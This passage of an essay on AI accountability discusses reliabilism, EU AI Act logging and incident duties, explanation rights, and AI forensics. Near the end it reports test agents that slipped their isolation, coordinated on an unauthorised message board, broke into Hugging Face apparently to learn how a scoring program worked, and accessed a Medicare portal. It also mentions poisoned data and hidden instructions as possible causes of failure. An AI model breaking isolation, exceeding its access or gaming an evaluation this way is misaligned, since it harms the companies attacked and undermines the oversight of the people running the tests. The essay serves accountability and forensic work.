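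Durán does not think accuracy is enough to justify a model's conclusions. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built a network that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 on AUROC, which measures how well a model separates two classes. Durán rejects its conclusions because no accepted theory connects criminality with the shape of a face. He adds that knowing which facial features the network used would not justify the conclusions either. But that knowledge could expose the problem, and in a footnote he allows that an explanation tool might show whether a model ignores scientifically relevant information.

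Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept the basic idea but consider it incomplete. They argue that the system and the person who interprets it must be reliable together. When a robot's screen reads "door, 100%", a novice may take this as certain, while an engineer who knows the system's limits does not. At the invented insurer, an adjuster who spends nine seconds on a denial is part of the process, so testing the agent alone does not cover the adjuster's part.

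Schmidt and Blatt also want the required success rate to rise with the harm an error would cause. Most affected people cannot assess a system themselves, so independent certifiers should do it for them, and those certifiers need to know the system's main design choices and expected weaknesses. Reliabilism therefore still requires some transparency. Schmidt and Blatt add that explainability may be an ethical requirement in many sensitive uses, however reliable the system is.

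The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read, instead of opaque models with explanations added afterwards. An added explanation must differ from the model somewhere, because one that matched it everywhere could replace it. She also disputes that readable models are usually less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful, structured data, which a scan of a handwritten note is not.

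The customer with the burst pipe is a hard case for reliabilism. The invented agent is right on 97% of claims, but that is weak evidence that a disputed denial was correct. Suppose the agent denies 1,000 claims a month, 100 of them wrongly. If half of the wrongly denied customers complain, and 5% of the correctly denied customers do, the insurer receives 50 justified complaints and 45 unjustified ones. The agent was wrong in more than half of the disputed cases, so citing its overall accuracy would be a poor answer to any of these customers.

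A reliabilist can reply that a complaint should start a different process, with its own error rate. If experienced adjusters examine the original evidence and rarely make mistakes, the customer has good grounds to accept their decision, and nobody has to explain the neural network. This is a good reply, but the adjusters need something specific to check. The customer can use the plumber's note to challenge a reason such as "The house was empty for eight weeks, and the policy excludes absences of more than 30 days", but not a statement that the system is 97% accurate.

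If the insurer had applied a readable rule, it would have refused the claim because of the same misreading, but the stated reason would certainly be the real one. With a language model, "eight weeks" might be a plausible explanation for a decision that had some other cause, and the insurer would need dozens of reruns to find out whether this had happened.

The insurer could use the language model only to read the documents and record the facts it finds, each linked to its place in the scan, and use a conventional program to apply the exclusion. Nobody could say exactly why the model misread a 3 as an 8, but the insurer could measure how often it misreads numbers, and the customer could correct this error by checking the note. This arrangement works only where the policy states a definite rule. Deciding whether a pipe burst suddenly or had leaked for months requires judgement, so the insurer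 would still depend on reruns and on a person who examines the evidence afresh.

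## What the law requires and what investigations have established

Detailed records and repeated reruns cost money, so an insurer might do only what the law requires. Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, that fall into this category. Annex I lists product laws, and AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by those laws can also be high-risk.

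Annex III mentions insurance only where AI assesses risks or sets prices for life and health insurance. It probably would not apply to the invented claims agent, which decides car and home claims, but it would apply to an agent the same insurer used to price life insurance.

### The duties in the AI Act

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it. An insurer that builds its own agent is both.

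| Article | Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime | Provider |
| 15 | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and maintain it | Provider |
| 19 and 26 | Keep the logs for at least six months | Provider (19) and deployer (26) |
| 73 | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Provider |
| 86 | Explain individual decisions to the people affected | Deployer |

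Article 15 does not specify what failure rate is "appropriate". Providers must declare their accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but the article does not require a confidence interval. A provider could test a system on 500 cases and declare it 97% accurate without adding that the true figure might be 95%.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates Article 15 into checks that an assessor could make, including stress tests, drift monitoring, deliberate faults and a way to hand control to a person. Under accuracy and uncertainty, the paper lists one check, whether confidence scores match performance. An agent that is often wrong can pass this check by stating low confidence, so an assessor would also need to set a limit on the failure rate. The paper does not present its list as exhaustive.

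The European Commission's *Article 12* lists three purposes for logs, which are identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, supporting the provider's monitoring after launch, and helping deployers monitor the system in use. It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Providers of other systems must decide which events to log to serve the three purposes.

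According to *Article 19*, published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. The firm's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers. If these rules covered the invented claim of 12 March, the insurer would have to keep the log until at least mid-September. The log should still exist if the customer complained in June, but the insurer might have lawfully deleted it by October.

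Both articles cover only logs under the organisation's own control, which leaves a gap when a company builds on someone else's model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examined this problem with a bank in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. The company that builds the high-risk system must comply, but the model's developer may hold the technical information needed to demonstrate compliance. The missing information also affects the deployer, which cannot oversee the system well or explain its output to an applicant if it knows little about how the system works.

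The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link to the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. This limit drops to 10 days for a death and to two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that needs more time can submit an incomplete report first.

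The European Commission's draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents treats an indirect link as sufficient. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* cites the guidance's example of an incorrect medical analysis.

Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate after an incident, but prohibits it from altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. An engineer may want to correct the faulty prompt immediately, but if the correction isn't recorded, investigators will be testing a different system from the one involved in the incident. To help stop the harm while keeping the evidence, the provider can switch the system off and copy its configuration before repairing anything.

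### When the duties apply

The accuracy and logging duties were due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, moved that date to 2 December 2027. The date for high-risk AI in Annex I products is now 2 August 2028. According to the regulation's preamble, the dates changed because the standards, the guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late.

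Providers are waiting for standards that include ISO/IEC 24970, on logging in AI systems. It is meant to provide common requirements and an information model for recording events, and it was still a draft in 2025. Until such standards are ready, each provider has to decide what a sufficient log contains without knowing whether regulators will agree. The amendment also drops a planned compulsory template for monitoring after launch. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance that includes a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

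Systems launched before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. Companies that use agents often replace the language model inside them, so the length of their exemption will depend on whether regulators treat that replacement as a significant design change.

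Articles 73 and 86 are in a chapter that the amendment did not postpone. Mahale infers that people have had a right to an explanation since 2 August 2026, although the logs that could support one will not be compulsory until December 2027. Two provisions count against this reading. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act. The exemption for existing systems also applies to the whole Act, with few exceptions, and every system in use today was launched before the postponed date. If this objection is right, Article 86 will help few people before December 2027.

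Insurers in Canada have an earlier deadline. Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, reported in July that banks and insurers had less than a year to show regulators how their AI makes decisions. The rules, in Guideline E-23 from the federal Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, take effect on 1 May 2027. They require institutions to keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each, and match the amount of testing and monitoring to that risk.

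E-23 covers models in general, including AI and models bought from other companies, so it would apply to the claims agent if the invented insurer were federally regulated in Canada. But it is mainly about managing models. An insurer could have a well-tested model and a complete inventory and still be unable to reconstruct the decision to deny one customer's claim.

### Logs that comply but cannot answer the question

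The same problem can arise under the AI Act. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a log can satisfy at least part of Article 12 without showing whether human oversight, the subject of Article 14, was possible. The argument concerns yes-or-no questions about particular events. A record is enough to answer such a question only if some procedure can work out the correct answer from its contents.

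Suppose the invented insurer's log records that an adjuster confirmed the denial nine seconds after the agent proposed it. The adjuster may have been able to open the plumber's note and overrule the agent, or the screen may have offered only a "confirm" button. The log entry would be the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from it which one occurred.

According to Janssen, a record must classify events in the terms the law uses to support a legal finding, for instance by marking a file as protected data. It must also contain the relation on which the finding depends, such as whether one message was derived from another or whether a permission was valid at the time. The table shows what a plain log of actions, times and permissions lacks.

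| Question | What the plain log shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the organisation? | An agent sent a message | Whether the content was protected and the recipient was outside |
| Could a person have intervened? | An action and its time | Who had the authority to stop it, and how long they had |
| Did a barrier between two departments hold? | One agent read a file and another sent a message | Whether the message used information from the file |
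| Was an agent's authority valid? | The agent used it | Whether anyone had revoked it, and whether it covered this action |

The third question might arise in a bank where one agent is allowed to read confidential files about a takeover and another is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. A breach occurs only if information passes from the first agent to the second, so a monitor that checks one action at a time will approve both actions. Adding more entries of the same kind to the log or protecting it against tampering does not help.

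Janssen's criterion is necessary but not sufficient, because a record can have the right categories and relations and still be false or incomplete. Its necessity is close to true by definition, since nobody can extract information that a record does not contain. The criterion's practical importance depends on how often real logs lack that information, and Janssen accepts that the criterion would be trivial if they usually contain it.

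Janssen has planned an experiment to test whether the missing information matters in practice, but the paper reports no results. Three panels of experts would answer the same questions about the same cases. The first would use a plain log, the second a log that shows where information came from, and the third a record with both categories and relations. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, the criterion would be wrong or trivial for that setting.

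Investigators can also use evidence outside the log. The insurer could produce the March version of the software to show what the adjuster's screen offered, and the adjuster could testify. Article 12 also requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", which a regulator could read as requiring more than a list of actions. Janssen's argument therefore shows that a compliant log may be insufficient by itself, which is a good reason to decide before launch which questions investigators should be able to answer from it.

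Janssen excludes explanations, fairness and robustness from the criterion. There is also no agreed standard for agent records in general. Mahale cites a survey which found that researchers have proposed ways to measure how well such records trace a run but have not agreed on definitions or tests.

### What a person must be told

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that are based on the output of an Annex III system and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are excluded. The right applies only where other EU law, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), does not already provide it.

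The EU Court of Justice explained the GDPR right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. She asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute over what information she should receive reached the court.

The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

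This suggestion resembles a counterfactual rerun. After rerunning the agent with a corrected note, the hypothetical insurer could tell the customer that the agent had read the absence as eight weeks, and that reading it as three weeks would usually have led to approval.

The "actually applied" requirement is harder to meet with a language model. Without reruns, an insurer could not safely copy an AI agent's written reasons into a letter.

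Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. The court held that a company cannot refuse an explanation merely by claiming secrecy. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved. An authority can therefore check an explanation against material that the customer never receives, provided the company has that material.

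The ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so the hypothetical insurer might argue that an adjuster confirmed the denial. That argument would be weak if the adjuster merely approved whatever the agent proposed. In 2023, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A record of what the adjuster saw and did would therefore help determine whether the customer has this right.

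### Machine output as evidence in court

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side offering expert testimony in a US federal court to show that the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. A proposed Rule 707 would extend these requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness, if that evidence would have to meet them when presented by an expert. Output from simple scientific instruments would be exempt. Public comments on the proposal closed in February 2026, and on the usual timetable the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

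Suppose the invented insurer offered as evidence the agent's finding that the house had stood empty for eight weeks. The agent's 97% success rate on test claims would be some evidence that its method was reliable, but little evidence that it had applied the method reliably to a faint handwritten 3. The scan would be a better way to check that than the agent's output.

English courts, by contrast, presume that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Parliament made this possible in 1999, when it repealed a requirement that parties relying on computer records first prove that the computer had been operating properly.

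The Post Office convictions exposed the weakness of the presumption. UK courts convicted more than 900 people who ran Post Office branches, many of them on evidence from Horizon, an accounting system that could show false shortfalls. Defendants who suspected an error had to point to evidence of it, but the Post Office and its supplier Fujitsu held the technical records. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by statute. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

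The presumption has another weakness for AI systems because they can make mistakes without malfunctioning, as the agent in the invented example did when it misread the plumber's note. A conventional program that gives a wrong total has usually malfunctioned. In the agent's case, a court could correctly presume that the computer was in working order without knowing whether the house had been empty for eight weeks. The scan itself and evidence about the agent's error rate on handwriting would be much more useful.

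### Investigating with full, partial or no access

How much an investigator can establish after a failure depends on which parts of the system they can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, distinguish three levels. With white-box access, the investigator has the model's weights and training data. With grey-box access, they have the logs, prompts and other parts of the deployed system, but not the model's internals. With black-box access, they see only inputs and outputs. The table summarises how the investigator's work changes with the level of access.

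| Stage | Full access | Partial access | Inputs and outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Weights, training data and logs | Prompts, logs, tool calls and retrieved documents | Transcripts, timing and visible behaviour |
| Preserve | Hash and sign the weights and datasets | Copy documents and settings before they change | Save transcripts, times and the stated model version |
| Analyse | Trace behaviour to training data, and compare model versions | Match log entries, and replay the available parts | Repeat queries, or build a substitute model |
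| Report | A detailed causal account that others can reproduce | A probable cause and a partial reconstruction | Findings about behaviour, with low confidence |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with a fictional financial adviser. An AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product for several weeks and then makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have poisoned the training data, corrupted a document the assistant retrieves, or hidden an instruction in its input. A model update or weak controls on payments could also be the cause.

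The advisory firm can inspect the documents, prompts and payment controls, but it cannot test the training data, as the model's developer can. An outside regulator sees only the harmful advice and has to infer the cause from experiments. These experiments may use a substitute model trained to imitate the original, and there is no established way to calculate how far findings about the substitute apply to the original. The regulator may also be querying a different version from the one that gave the advice, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun list how to confirm the version reliably as an open problem.

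The three levels are idealised, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge. A developer may have the weights but not the firm's documents, and so could miss a corrupted document that the firm would find quickly. The party with the most access may also be responsible for the failure. An outside investigator who can compel both the developer and the firm to share records could learn more than either could alone.

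Investigators also lose access to evidence over time. The model's internal activity disappears almost immediately, and the assembled input may not last much longer. Logs last until someone deletes them, while weights and training records may last for years. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to begin with the shortest-lived evidence they can reach. In the invented insurer's case, an investigator in June could no longer observe the computation from March, but could still examine the input if the insurer had saved it.

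### The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI had the models and ran the tests, but such access to the evidence is of little use until someone knows there is something to investigate.

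OpenAI and METR both published accounts in August. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The surviving messages made it possible to study how the agents had worked together, which a log of each agent's final result would not have shown.

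METR judged that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than at stealing the answers. The agents' reason for taking part is less certain than the number that did, because messages and written reasoning can leave out what influenced a model.

The delay was longer in the case of a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access took place in June 2026, OpenAI discovered it between one and three months later, in August, and notification followed in September. A system that kept full records for only 24 hours, as Temel suggests for robots, would have deleted most of the detail before the discovery. Logs kept for the AI Act's minimum of six months would still have been available.

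The 15-day reporting period in Article 73 of the AI Act starts when the provider or deployer becomes aware of an incident. The rule does not cover an incident in Australia, but the dates show a limitation of rules like it. If it had applied, the period would have started in August, and the weeks since June would not have counted.
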